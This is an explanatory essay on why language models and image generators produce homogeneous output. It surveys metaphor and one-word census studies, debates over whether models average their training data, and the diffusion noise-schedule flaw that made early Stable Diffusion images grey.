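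Those responses came from a different, mostly newer group of models, so the team repeated the exercise on 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. The river metaphor was even more common in these, at 90.2%, followed by a thief at 4.5% and weaving at 3.3%. In both collections, one metaphor dominates and many others appear rarely.

The responses in the newer collection were less varied than their 37 different comparisons suggest, because 26 of those comparisons appeared only in responses that offered several metaphors. There were 132 such responses out of 750, and five of the 15 models wrote nearly all of them. Among the 617 responses that settled on one metaphor, 85.1% used a river.

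A standard way to summarise such a distribution is the effective number of options. If p_i is the share of each metaphor, then

effective number = exp(−sum of p_i × ln p_i)

Three equally common metaphors give exactly 3. The 617 single-metaphor responses give 1.86, so they were slightly less varied than an even split between two metaphors. The first criticism therefore corrects how the concentration was described, but the concentration is no smaller. It also shows that the models can produce the rarer metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues see this as a reason to try better prompts, whereas Jiang and colleagues call for changes in training.

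Answers about time are also unusually similar. Schaeffer and colleagues chose twelve topics, including love, food, travel and the Internet, before collecting any data, then sorted samples of the answers by core idea. The most common idea accounted for 68% of the sampled answers about time and 71.5% of those about change, but only 24% of those about food and 23% of those about nature. Someone who asks several chatbots for a metaphor about nature should see much more variety than the river example suggests.

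### What counts as a high similarity score?

The second criticism is that the 0.8 threshold is less strict than it looks. Only about 0.05% of answers to different prompts pass it, but those answers have no topic, vocabulary or format in common. Any two sensible replies to the same request would score higher, whoever wrote them.

Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a harder comparison, using pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas. One answer might compare time to a river and the other to a thief. They identified such pairs in the original data in two ways. A language model sorted the answers to 15 prompts by idea, and a clustering program grouped the embeddings of the answers to 50 prompts. With the first method, the different-idea pairs had a median similarity of 0.70, and 20% were above 0.8. With the second, the median was 0.72, and 32% were above 0.8.

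In the original paper, 61.2% of same-prompt pairs scored above 0.8, even with sampling meant to increase variety. That is 3.1 times the rate for different-idea pairs by the first method and 1.9 times by the second. The effect is still real, but a high score for any single pair is weak evidence of convergence, because about a quarter of pairs that express different ideas would also pass the 0.8 threshold.

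The harder comparison may also understate how alike the answers are. All of them came from models, so a style that every model shares would raise the scores of the different-idea pairs too. Measuring this effect would require answers written by people, and Jiang and colleagues collected none. Their human participants only rated the models' answers.

This gap matters especially for the river, one of the oldest metaphors for time, going back to Heraclitus. People might choose it just as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but they didn't use the answers from their online participants because they suspected a language model had written most of them. There is some evidence from other tasks. Wenger and Kenett, cited by Parikh, found that models' answers to creativity tests were far more similar to each other than people's answers were.

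### The One-Word Census

Parikh avoids the problem of thresholds by asking for one word, with prompts of the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Of the 96 prompts, 95 name a category, from cheeses to virtues, and the other is completely open ("Pick a word"). In the October 2026 version, 105 models from more than twenty developers answered each prompt, generally eight times, in separate conversations at a requested temperature of 1. This produced 78,348 usable answers.

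Oak made up 95% of the models' answers for trees, hammer 95% for tools, rose 92% for flowers and carrot 92% for vegetables. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer had a share of at least 80%. The concentration was weaker elsewhere, with a median share of 58% for the top answer, and weakest for virtues, where honesty led with 23%. For "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity" and about 5% were "apple", the second most common answer.

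The one-word limit doesn't explain this agreement. When Parikh dropped the limit and took the first answer from each longer reply, oak still had 95% and rose had 85%. Names were an exception. The leading painter was Picasso in one-word answers but Vincent van Gogh without the limit.

Models that don't give the most common answer still tend to agree with each other. When they named a condiment other than ketchup, it was mustard 91% of the time, and when they named an inventor other than Edison, it was Tesla 95% of the time. In an earlier round with 44 models, Parikh asked for "an unusual fruit". Durian made up 44% of the answers and rambutan 34%.

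To compare models, Parikh gives every answer a surprisal score, which is higher when other models rarely give that answer:

surprisal = −log2((c + 1) / (N + V))

In this formula, c is the number of times the other models gave the same answer, N is the total number of answers they gave, and V is the number of distinct answers. With hundreds of answers, the added 1 and V hardly change a common answer's score. An answer with a 95% share scores about −log2(0.95), or 0.07 bits, and one with a 50% share scores about 1 bit. Without these additions, an answer that no other model gave would have an infinite score. With 832 answers from other models and ten distinct answers in all, such an answer scores log2(842), or about 9.7 bits.

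A model's overall score is the average over all its answers. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most conventional, at 1.00 bits. The average was 1.54 for models from the leading American developers and 1.59 for Chinese ones, so country of origin made almost no difference. Small open models averaged 2.33, and models that hobbyists or small companies had tuned for a distinct persona averaged 2.50. Microsoft's small Phi-4 was the most unusual, at 5.30 bits. 32% of its answers were unique to it, but some of these were mistakes, such as naming "barometer" as a type of weather.

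A model can score high by repeating answers that most other models don't give, or by varying its answers from one try to the next. Claude Fable 5 repeated itself, choosing gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit all eight times. WizardLM-2 scored 3.04 bits because its answers varied. When Parikh requested a temperature of 0, its score fell to 0.94, the lowest of all, because its most likely answers were the same as other models'. Parikh couldn't run this check on every model because 47 of the 105 services ignored the temperature setting.

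Reasoning before answering made models more conventional. Across 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, the average score was 1.54 bits with reasoning and 2.10 bits without it.

### Are people more varied?

Unlike the Hivemind study, the census has a human comparison. Parikh compared the models' answers with norms published in 2004, which record how often American students put each word first when asked to list members of a category. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories that appear in both studies. On average, the top answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first responses.

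For trees, 95% of the models' answers were oak, compared with 31% of the students'. The models also rarely gave some answers that were popular with people. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of the students, but it made up only 3 of the models' 828 answers.

The two exceptions were occupations and countries. On occupations, people and models were practically tied. On countries, 66% of the students named the United States, where they lived. The models, which have no home country, named it twice in 820 answers and spread the rest over Japan, France, Canada and others.

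The comparison is imperfect because the students wrote long lists while the models gave one word, and each student counted once while each model answered eight times. Parikh corrected for the repeated answers by counting each model once, using its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with complete human data. The gap grew, with 75% of models but only 34% of people choosing their group's top answer. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the people. A broader sample of people would probably be even more varied, since students at American universities are a fairly narrow group.

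However, small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change the models' answers. "Name a gemstone" produced one of the most even splits in the census, with diamond at 30% and sapphire at 27%. When Parikh used the psychologists' phrase, "a precious stone", diamond rose to 88%. The exact percentages therefore depend on the wording of the prompt. The finding that models' answers are more concentrated than people's is more reliable, because it holds in nearly every category.

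### Do models just pick the most common word?

Parikh compared models' answers with word counts from several large collections of text. The models' top answer was the most frequent word among the candidates in only 14 of the 96 categories, which suggests that models don't simply repeat the words they have seen most often. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but only 4 of 828 answers named "potato" as a vegetable. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 different words that models picked.

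Word frequency also doesn't explain how dominant the winning answers are. If models had drawn their answers in proportion to word frequency, the winning answer's share would have averaged 12% instead of 63%. More common words did tend to get more answers in 82 of 95 categories, so frequency has some influence.

This rules out only the simplest form of the idea that models copy what is common. The counts include every use of a word, and most people who write "potato" aren't giving an example of a vegetable. Models could still have learned which examples people typically give, then exaggerated the pattern. In open models that Parikh tested partway through training, supervised fine-tuning shifted answers towards the common ones more than any other single step did.

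### Are newer models more alike?

In four of the six largest model families, newer releases gave more conventional answers. GPT's score fell from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and Gemini's from 2.11 for 2.5 Pro to 1.20 for 3.8 Flash. Scores for Grok and Qwen also fell, from just under 2 bits to 1.20 for their newest large models.

Claude's scores also fell at first, from 2.29 for Claude 3 Haiku to the record low of Opus 4.5. Some later models scored higher, with Fable 5 at 1.76 and Sonnet 5.5 at 1.98, but Opus 5.5 stayed low at 1.35. DeepSeek's scores show no steady trend. Version 3.2 scored 3.23, about twice as high as the previous version in the census, and the fourth generation returned to between 1.8 and 1.9. According to DeepSeek's documentation, version 3.2 and that previous version descend from the same base model, so later training must have caused the difference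 between them.

Across all six families, the trend towards convention is weak (a correlation of −0.27 between release order and score). When Parikh compares small models only with small ones and large with large, the correlation shrinks to −0.12, which could easily be chance. The newest releases in a family are often small, fast versions, which may be more conventional for reasons other than being new. This is too little evidence to conclude that all models are steadily converging.

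Models from the same family also share some rare answers. Parikh compared models on the answers that weren't the most popular, and for 56 of 93 models the closest match came from the same family. A general tendency to avoid popular answers would have produced only about 43 such matches. This fits with Sun and colleagues' success in telling chatbots apart. Even when two chatbots give the same answer, their wording can be recognisably different.

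### How alike are generated images?

Most of the evidence on images concerns how much a single generator repeats itself. Albuquerque and colleagues compared five generators on 86 pairs of a concept and an attribute, such as apples and their colour. Each generator made 20 images per concept, which the researchers arranged in random sets of eight. Raters saw two generators' sets side by side, counted the variants in each, and chose the more diverse set. The study gathered 24,591 judgements, and the raters agreed closely with each other.

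Google's Imagen 3 and Black Forest Labs' Flux 1.1 ranked highest for variety, and no other generator did significantly better than either of them. Two older Google models, Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2, didn't beat any of the others. On this evidence, the newer generators were more varied than the older ones. Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, but Google's models finished at both ends of the ranking, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. All five have since been superseded, so we can infer little from the ranking about the generators of 2026.

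The judgements also allowed a test of the Vendi Score, a popular automatic measure of diversity. It is an effective number like the one for metaphors, computed from the similarities between the images' embeddings. Eight identical images score 1, and eight with nothing in common score 8. The set with the higher score matched the raters' choice about 65% of the time, excluding ties. Agreement rose to about 80% when the raters' counts differed by more than four. The score can therefore detect a generator that keeps returning nearly the same picture, but it is unreliable for finer comparisons.

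A generator can vary colours and materials while repeating the same symbol, so *ACVA-Bench*, which found the wedding rings and birds in GPT-Image-2's pictures, measured this repetition separately. Wang and colleagues had a model describe the central metaphor of each picture, then compared both the descriptions and the pictures. The two measures correlated only moderately, at about 0.54. Of the 900 sets of three images, 15.8% looked varied but had little variety of metaphor. GLM-Image, for example, varied the look of its pictures of "tradition" and "good fortune" but used the same metaphor each time.

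Images can also vary because some fail to convey the concept. Only 10.2% of NextStep-1.1's images conveyed it, so many of its varied pictures had missed the concept. Wang and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 440 sets in which at least two images had succeeded. Varied pictures that repeated the same metaphor were almost as common in those sets as overall, at 15.5%.

The generators also used some symbols for more than one concept. They drew similar handshakes, contracts and raised hands for both "oath" and "promise". A model shown one of these pictures and asked to choose between the two words was right 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

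Neither benchmark directly measures whether different generators converge on the same picture. The studies that come closest suggest that their pictures differ. Naseh and colleagues could usually identify which generator made a picture, and *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) found that pictures from four open generators, including FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image, were easy to tell apart. The second study used one default setting per model, and its results may not carry over to proprietary generators.

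These findings conflict less with the evidence from text than they seem to. Image embeddings pick up colour, lighting and finish along with the subject, whereas the One-Word Census removes style. Two generators that both draw freedom as a bird could still be easy to tell apart by how they paint the feathers. An equivalent census for images would have to compare the subjects that generators draw.

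Both image benchmarks also lack pictures made by people. Wang and colleagues suggest that conventional symbols explain many of the repeated metaphors, and human illustrators use those symbols too. Until someone gives illustrators the same 150 words, we can't say whether GPT-Image-2 draws marriage as rings and hearts more often than they would.

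## Is the generic style an average of the training data?

A common explanation for the sameness is that a model blends its training data and returns the average. Some people who give this explanation are referring to the mean, others to the mode, and Roland Meyer thinks the source material was already generic before any model was trained on it.

### Blurry copies and mixed paint

In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compares ChatGPT to a JPEG, an image file that saves space by discarding detail. A heavily compressed copy of the web can't keep everyone's exact words, so it keeps statistical patterns and fills the gaps between them. Chiang likens this to a program that restores a lost pixel by averaging the pixels around it. He calls ChatGPT a "blur" tool for paragraphs. When a user asks it to describe losing a sock in the dryer in the style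 of the Declaration of Independence, it writes something that lies between the two.

Bad JPEGs look fuzzy, though, while ChatGPT's sentences are clear. Chiang explains this with the example of a Xerox photocopier that miscopied a floor plan in 2013. The three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. To save space, the machine stored one copy of any patches that looked alike, and it printed 14.13 in all three rooms, in legible figures. The example illustrates a confident error well, but the error is closer to mode collapse than to averaging. The copier repeated one real label, whereas the average of the three areas is 17.55.

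Chiang later applied the idea to style in *Why A.I. Isn’t Going to Make Art* (2024). A ten-thousand-word story takes roughly ten thousand choices, and a hundred-word prompt supplies about a hundred of them. One way for the program to fill in the rest, Chiang writes, is to "take an average of the choices that other writers have made". Chiang considers that average the least interesting set of choices possible and blames it for bland prose. The essay also mentions another way, imitating a particular writer, so Chiang doesn't claim that all generated text is an average.

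The artist Hito Steyerl makes a similar claim about pictures in *Mean Images* (2023), calling AI images "statistical renderings" that "converge around the average, the median". Steyerl compares them to the composites that the eugenicist Francis Galton made in the 1880s by overlaying photographs of faces to show supposed types, such as "criminal". Photographs of Steyerl are in the training data of Stable Diffusion, and when asked for a picture of the artist it produced an unflattering portrait. Steyerl takes the portrait to show how society sees its subject, and plays on the sense of "mean" as unkind. Steyerl also observes that these renderings, although they come from averages, end up at "extreme and unattainable outliers" such as anorexic bodies, which is puzzling because the average person isn't anorexic.

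An average can differ from the most probable result, but an everyday explanation of the generic style treats them as the same. In *i sound the same as everyone else*, from the marketing newsletter elfingrowth, a hundred company founders each pour their own colour of paint into one bucket and get brown. The same passage says that a model returns the most probable version of whatever the user asks for, and that the most probable version of anything is its average. Brown is the average of the founders' colours, though none of them brought it. If 30 of them had brought red and no other colour was as popular, the most probable colour would be red. A machine that always returned the most probable colour would be just as monotonous as the bucket, but its output would be bright red instead of brown.

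In a passage quoted on jmason.ie (2024), the musician Brian Eno asks why a system built "to take the next most probable step" should ever produce surprising results. He is describing the mode, the most probable choice.

### Pictures that were generic already

Meyer, who described the glow of Midjourney's early images, gives another explanation, based on where the training pictures come from. In *Platform Realism*, Meyer borrows the title phrase from Jacob Birken and uses it for "a second-order aesthetic of generic images". Developers need enormous numbers of pictures with text attached, and they find many of them on platforms such as Flickr, Pinterest and Shopify, where users have already sorted and labelled them. The pictures above web articles are often stock photographs, which stage an abstract idea so that anyone can read it at a glance. A generator trained on such material learns from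 pictures that people had already made to fit a label.

Meyer's main example is Paragraphica, a lensless "camera" by the artist Bjørn Karmann. It collects the time, the weather and nearby points of interest, turns them into a prompt, and has a generator make the picture. On a sunny afternoon in a park, it produces a picture of a park that doesn't exist, based on what the model associates with parks, afternoons and sunshine. Meyer calls the result an instant stock image.

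If the source material is to blame rather than blending, a model that reproduced its training data without averaging it would still make glossy pictures, and new training data would change the style. Elcott and Trombley's experiment supports this, since further training on Dorothea Lange's photographs changed the style of Stable Diffusion XL even though the method of generating images stayed the same.

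### The reply that models sample

Peter Bauman, editor in chief of Le Random, which collects and writes about digital art, replies to Chiang, Steyerl and the AI critic Gary Marcus in *A Mean Defense* (2025). Bauman's main argument is that models "sample from learned distributions" rather than average or merge their training examples. A model that has learned how faces vary generates a new face, with its own skin tone, expression and lighting, rather than a blurry blend of the faces it was trained on. Bauman blames dull results on the prompt, and compares blaming the model to blaming a paintbrush for a boring painting.

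Bauman acknowledges that the critics know models don't literally blend pixels and that their main worry is cultural. The technical claim is still worth testing because Chiang does link blandness to averaging.

However, sampling by itself doesn't guarantee variety. When chatbots in the One-Word Census named a tree, nearly all the answers were oak. The answers were sampled from a distribution that contained very little besides oak.

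### Why the best single guess is an average

Suppose a number is either +3 or −3, with equal odds, and a model has to guess it. The model may give only one guess, a, and training penalises the square of its error. The expected penalty is

½ × (3 − a)² + ½ × (−3 − a)² = a² + 9

because the terms −6a and +6a in the two squares cancel out before the halving. A guess of 3 is exactly right half the time and costs 18 on average. A guess of 0 is never right and costs 9, which is the lowest possible. The best guess under squared error is always the mean of the possible values, even if that value never occurs. If +3 had a probability of three quarters, the best guess would be 1.5.

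The same thing happens to every pixel when a model has to produce one best guess at a picture. If the edge of a black cat's ear against a white wall could lie in any of five neighbouring columns of pixels, the safest guess is a ramp of greys across all five, which a viewer sees as blur. If the cat might be black or white, the safest guess for its fur is grey. The critics' description is literally correct for this kind of model. It returns an average of the possibilities, which looks like one of Galton's composites.

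This result depends on how training penalises errors. If it penalised the plain distance from the truth instead of its square, every guess between −3 and +3 would have an average penalty of 3, and 0 would have no advantage. A model that can state probabilities can assign one to each possible answer instead of compromising on a single guess.

Language models do output probabilities. In their basic training, the penalty for each token is −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose the next word after some text is "magazines" 49% of the time and "newspapers" 43% of the time, as in Jo's *Family Feud* question. The average penalty is lowest when the model gives "magazines" 0.49 and "newspapers" 0.43. If it gives "magazines" 0.9 instead, the larger penalties when the next word is "newspapers" outweigh the smaller ones when it is "magazines". A base model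 that fitted its data perfectly, sampled at a temperature of 1, would therefore give the rarer answers as often as people do. Bauman is right to that extent, and if a chatbot overuses the favourite, the cause must be an imperfect fit, the sampling settings or later training.

### How averages turn into a sharp picture

Diffusion models look like a counterexample, because their training does use squared error. The network learns to estimate the noise in a picture, which is equivalent to estimating the original picture, since subtracting the noise leaves the picture. The estimate that minimizes squared error is an average of all the training images that could be under the noise, weighted by how likely each one is. The network computes such an average at every step, yet the finished picture is sharp.

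Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, works through the smallest possible case, a training set of two numbers, −1 and +1. The same formulas work for −3 and +3. Let x be the noisy value and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Then

P(+3) = 1 / (1 + exp(−6x/σ²))

best guess = 3 × P(+3) − 3 × P(−3)

If we start from a noisy value of 4 and halve the noise at each step, each step moves the value halfway towards the current best guess.

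| Noise σ | Noisy value x | Probability of +3 | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.00 | 56% | 0.36 |
| 5 | 2.18 | 63% | 0.77 |
| 2.5 | 1.47 | 80% | 1.83 |
| 1.25 | 1.65 | 99.8% | 2.99 |
| 0.625 | 2.32 | over 99.9% | 3.00 |

The last step removes the remaining noise and leaves 3.

In the first row, the noise is so large that a value of 4 is almost as likely to have come from −3 as from +3, and the best guess is 0.36, close to the useless 0. A model that jumped straight to its answer would return that guess, the equivalent of a blurred picture. The diffusion model goes only part of the way and then estimates again. Because the first guess is slightly closer to +3, the step moves the value to a place where +3 is more probable, and the next guess is closer still. A run that starts from −4 ends at −3 in the same way, so across many runs half the results are +3, half are −3, and none are 0.

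Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe the same feedback for whole pictures. Each step pulls the noisy picture towards every training image at once, hardest towards those it most resembles. The closer it gets to one of them, the harder that one pulls, until a single image has all the weight. The averages along the way record how undecided the process still is, and by the end nothing is undecided. (Some models do drift towards medium brightness, but for a separate reason.)

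Both papers stress that a diffusion model that learned its task perfectly could therefore only return copies of its training images. Anything new in its output comes from the network's failure to meet its training target. If any blending occurs, it must come from how the network misses that target.

### Samples that fall between the modes

One such failure is a kind of blending. When little noise is left, the correct guess in the example above jumps from −3 to +3 as x crosses zero. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions, so they replace the jump with a ramp. A sample that lands on the ramp can settle at a value between −3 and +3.

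Aithal, Maini and colleagues named this effect in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024). They trained a small diffusion model on 50,000 numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3, then drew 100 million samples. Some fell in the gaps between clusters, where there was no training data. When the researchers moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, far fewer samples fell in the wider gap. More training data and more denoising steps also made in-between samples rarer. With 25 clusters in a square grid, samples appeared between nearest neighbours but not across the diagonals. When the researchers replaced the network's estimates with the exact formula, the in-between samples vanished, which is good evidence that the network's smoothing had caused them.

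Chen calculates where such samples end up. In the case of −1 and +1, a number δ between 0 and 1 measures how closely the network follows the jump, with smaller values for heavier smoothing. A sample at position x in the smoothed middle region finishes at x / (1 − δ). If δ is 0.5 when the sample is at 0.2, it finishes at 0.4, whereas exact denoising would have taken it to +1. The smoothing doesn't affect samples beyond position 0.5, which still reach +1.

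Interpolation between training images can add objects to a picture instead of blurring it. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on simple black-and-white images with three columns, one each for a triangle, a square and a pentagon. Each shape had a 50% chance of appearing. About 5% of the generated images contained the same shape twice, which never happened in the training data. The model had blended examples in its internal representation of the image, and this produced an extra shape, such as a second square. The researchers then trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background. Some of the generated hands had six, seven or eight fingers, but the researchers saw no blurred ones.

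Mode interpolation is a poor explanation for the AI look because it produces things that are rare or impossible in the training data, while people usually complain about things that are far too common. By late 2024, the leading generators had also nearly stopped producing extra fingers, but their images still had the airbrushed finish.

### Where new pictures come from

If a perfect model only copies its training data, a useful model has to be imperfect in a way that produces something new. Chen proposes that smoothing is this imperfection. In the two-number case, smoothing fills the gap between the training points with new values, and with many training images it could produce new pictures that lie between known ones. However, the results are mostly about points on a line or a simple curve, which are much simpler than photographs.

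Kamb and Ganguli's theory gives a different explanation for novelty in images generated by convolutional networks. These networks compute each pixel from a small patch around it. Except near the picture's edges, they have no information about where the patch lies. The best such a network can do is pull every patch towards a similar patch from anywhere in any training image. Distant parts of the picture can follow different training images, producing a mosaic.

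Their simplest example has a training set of two pictures, one entirely black and one entirely white. A perfect model would return only those two, and a model that averaged them would return grey. A model that processes three-by-three patches produces a vast number of new pictures, in which every pixel is pure black or white and matches the majority colour of its patch.

The theory also predicts individual pictures. When Kamb and Ganguli's formula started from the same static as a trained network, its output matched the network's with a median r² of 0.94 to 0.96 (1 is a perfect match) for the best type of network on each of four standard datasets. The match was weaker, at 0.77, for a network with attention, a component that lets distant parts of a picture influence each other. A theory of pure copying did much worse, at 0.48. The pictures were tiny and the networks took no written prompts,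 so the formula can't be applied directly to Midjourney or GPT-Image-2.

The mosaic offers an alternative explanation for surplus limbs. Late in the process, the networks used patches less than about five pixels wide, so part of the picture could become a trouser leg without any information about how many legs were already there. The formula predicted three-legged trousers in the same places where the trained networks generated them. Aithal and colleagues attribute what looks like the same error to smoothing, and both could contribute.

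Meyer says image synthesis is completely different from collage, because the model keeps only condensed patterns and has no access to its training images. That seems a fair description of large generators, but "collage" is nearly the right word for the small networks in Kamb and Ganguli's tests. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026), which builds on their work, uses the phrase "a kind of mosaic of training data". In both cases, a model can make new pictures by arranging sharp pieces in new ways, without averaging whole pictures.

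### What a vague prompt leaves open

Bauman also claims that users get dull output because they ask for it. Chiang's count of choices gives this some support, since a short prompt leaves nearly every choice to the model. Simon argues in *Beyond Slop* that ten artists given the same prompt would probably make ten very different works, because interpreting the prompt is the creative part.

Vagueness alone shouldn't make output generic, though. The less a prompt specifies, the more training images fit it, so a generator that sampled faithfully from those images should produce more varied output. "A cat" should produce cats of more colors than "a black cat" does. If a generator responds to an open prompt such as "freedom" with one bird after another, something else has narrowed its output, and the vague prompt only makes that default visible.

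Developers can also change the default at will. Meyer gave Midjourney the one-word prompt "family" in March 2023, when version 5 had just switched to a stock-photography look with more ethnic diversity. The next release, version 5.1, made whiteness the norm again, though the family pictures on the web can't have changed much between the two releases. In ChatGPT, the chatbot rewrites a request for a picture of a family before passing it to DALL-E. It may add a mention of diversity and a picnic, which then comes from the rewritten prompt rather than from an average of family photographs.

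Careful prompting helps. Eno recommends ruling out clichés one by one, with blunt instructions such as "Don't rhyme moon with June!", and then filtering the results rigorously. Chiang describes how the film director Bennett Miller made more than 100,000 images with DALL-E 2 to get the twenty in a gallery exhibition. Those twenty, dreamlike scenes in soft sepia, look nothing like the usual output, so the model could clearly produce more than its defaults. But Miller kept about one image in 5,000, and has said that later versions of DALL-E wouldn't give comparable results. The comparison with a paintbrush fails here because a brush has no default style, let alone one that its manufacturer can change with an update.

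### Mean, mode or common stock?

The mean is the weakest explanation for the generic style. It describes models that must give a single best guess, which chatbots and diffusion models don't do. It also predicts the wrong look, since an average of many photographs is soft and greyish, whereas people complain that AI images are too crisp, glossy and colourful.

The mode describes the generic style much better than the average does. Oak and the river of time are answers that models give far too often, not blends of other answers, and for oak a comparison with human figures shows this. The blog essay *epistemic calibration* describes the problem as a drift towards "preferred modes", after which a model no longer represents things in proportion. The mode here is the typical answer to a request, which isn't the same as the most common word on the web. The models' most common answers in the census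 were seldom the most frequent words, and "oak" is the typical answer to a request for a tree rather than the most common tree word. The mode doesn't explain the sameness, though. Basic training rewards a language model for keeping the proportions of its data, so something else has to push it towards the most typical answers.

Stock photography helps explain what the peaks look like, at least in pictures. It also solves Steyerl's puzzle, because very thin bodies are rare among people but common in advertising, and generators are trained on the advertising. Meyer offers examples and interpretation but doesn't measure how much of the training data looks like stock photography. The experiment with Lange's photographs also supports this explanation.

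For text, neither the mode of the training data nor its common stock of phrases and images fully explains the generic style. Models that compare time to a river may be repeating an old cliché too often. But Juzek and Ward couldn't trace the words ChatGPT overuses to the kinds of text it was probably trained on, and "tapestry", which GPT-4o overuses, was never a cliché in news reports. The overuse of such words probably comes from some later stage of training.

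## Why do some AI images come out muddy and others oversaturated?

Some of the look of AI images comes from how the model is trained and run, whatever pictures it learned from. A training flaw left one popular generator unable to make very dark or very bright images, so its pictures looked grey and muddy. By contrast, guidance, the setting that controls how strongly the prompt steers a picture, exaggerates colours and features. It also makes pictures more alike.

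### Why Stable Diffusion couldn't draw black

*Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, on easy prompts such as "Solid black color" and "A white background". On a scale from −1 (black) to 1 (white), the versions available at the time, up to 2.1, always produced images with an average brightness near 0, even when the prompt called for a much darker or lighter image.

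The cause lay in the noise schedule, the list of weights that developers use when they mix training pictures with static. In Stable Diffusion, the picture's weight never fell to zero, as it should. At the last of the 1,000 noise levels, the mixture was

x = 0.068265 × (original image) + 0.997667 × (random noise)

The ratio of the two squared weights, known as the signal-to-noise ratio, was 0.004682. For pure static it would be 0.

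That much noise hides a picture at 7% strength but not its average brightness, because noise mostly cancels out in an average. Suppose the network's input is a grid of 64 by 64 brightness values. The noise in each value has a standard deviation of about 1, while the noise in the average of all 4,096 values has a standard deviation 64 times smaller, about 0.016. An all-white picture shifts that average by 0.068, more than four times the smaller standard deviation. During training, the network therefore learns to rely on the noisy version's average to estimate the picture's brightness.

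When the program generates a new picture, it starts from pure static. The static averages almost exactly 0, which the network has learned to associate with medium brightness, so it produces a picture of medium brightness. In the example, the static would have to average 0.068 for the network to treat it as a white picture, which happens by chance about once in 170,000 draws. This is even less likely for larger pictures. *A Probabilistic Formulation of Offset Noise in Diffusion Models* (Kutsuna, 2024) shows that the average of the static tends to be closer to 0 as the number of values grows.

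Common sampling programs made the problem worse. To save time, they use only some of the 1,000 noise levels, and many skip level 1,000, the noisiest. A ten-step run might use levels 901, 801 and so on down to 1. The network then receives pure static at level 901, although the training examples at that level contained even more of the original picture than those at level 1,000.

Other noise schedules also leave some of the picture in the final noising step, but less of it. The picture's weight at that step is about 0.006 in the "linear" schedule and 0.00005 in the "cosine" one, so the effect is harder to notice.

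### How developers repaired it

One remedy, offset noise, hides the clue. During training, developers add a random shift to the noise, the same at every position in a channel (one of the layers of numbers that make up a picture). In the version Lin and colleagues describe, the shift has a standard deviation of 0.1, larger than the 0.068 that an all-white picture contributes to the average. The average no longer reveals much about the picture, so the network learns to ignore it and can set the brightness itself. Stable Diffusion XL, the successor to these models, uses this technique.

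Lin and colleagues say offset noise is a trick that doesn't fix the underlying fault and may make pictures too dark or too bright. Kutsuna later developed a version with a firmer mathematical basis, which also adds a random shift to the static at the start of generation. On artificial data with brightness spread evenly from black to white, it reproduced that spread better than a standard diffusion model, especially when each example contained many values.

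Lin and colleagues preferred to correct the schedule, rescaling the weights so that the last level is pure noise. Estimating the noise at that level is trivial, because the answer is the input itself, so the network has to estimate something else. They trained it to estimate a mixture of noise and picture that, at the last level, consists of the picture alone.

At that level, the network has only the prompt as information, so its best guess under squared error is the average of all the pictures that fit the prompt. The corrected model behaved this way. For "An astronaut riding a horse", its first estimate was almost the same whatever static it started from, and the results began to differ only at the next step.

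The team tested the repairs by training one copy of Stable Diffusion 2.1 further with them and another on the same data without them. The repaired model could make solid black and white backgrounds. It also scored slightly better on FID, which measures how far a set of generated pictures is from a set of real ones (21.66 compared with 22.96; lower is better). The repairs included a change to guidance, so the schedule may not account for all of the improvement in the score.

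### Do current generators still have the flaw?

Flow-matching models avoid it by design. They mix picture and noise according to

x_t = (1 − t) × (original image) + t × (random noise)

and at t = 1 nothing of the picture remains. FLUX.2 Klein, a recent open generator, uses this formula, according to Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*. *Diff2Flow* (2025) describes a direct test of the difference. When the researchers converted Stable Diffusion 2.1 to flow matching and trained it further, it produced true blacks and whites where the original tended to give grey tones.

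The flaw therefore remains mainly in old models, some of which are still in use. In 2026, for example, Pfrommer and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 with its original schedule.

Outsiders can't check the noise schedules of closed generators. Yan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-ImgEval*, had to guess even the basic design of the image generator in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They trained a classifier on 10,000 pictures from each of two kinds of generator, and it consistently labeled GPT-4o's pictures as coming from a diffusion model. This is decent evidence about the type of model, but it doesn't show what noise levels the model uses.

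### Does compression remove texture?

Most diffusion models work on a compressed version of the picture. An encoder network shrinks each training picture to a small grid of numbers, and a decoder network turns a finished grid back into pixels. Stable Diffusion compresses the 786,432 colour values in a 512 by 512 pixel picture to 16,384 numbers, or 48 times fewer. The grid can't record every pore and grain of sand, so the decoder has to fill in some of the detail. If it averages the plausible possibilities, skin comes out smooth. Developers try to prevent this by also penalising the decoder for blurry results.

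Compression could therefore explain some of the missing fine detail in Midjourney's pictures, but how much is unknown. *CSFlow* (2026) works out which sizes of detail a flow-matching model creates at each step, then gives more weight to the steps that matter most to the human eye. This made the pictures look more realistic, but errors such as missing legs were as common as before. *CSFlow* leaves to future work the question of how detail in a picture corresponds to detail in the compressed grid.

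Compression may not be the main cause of airbrushed skin. Stable Diffusion XL came much closer to Dorothea Lange's style after further training on her photographs, and this kind of training normally leaves the encoder and decoder unchanged. If the decoder couldn't produce rough skin and worn cloth, the training should have helped much less.

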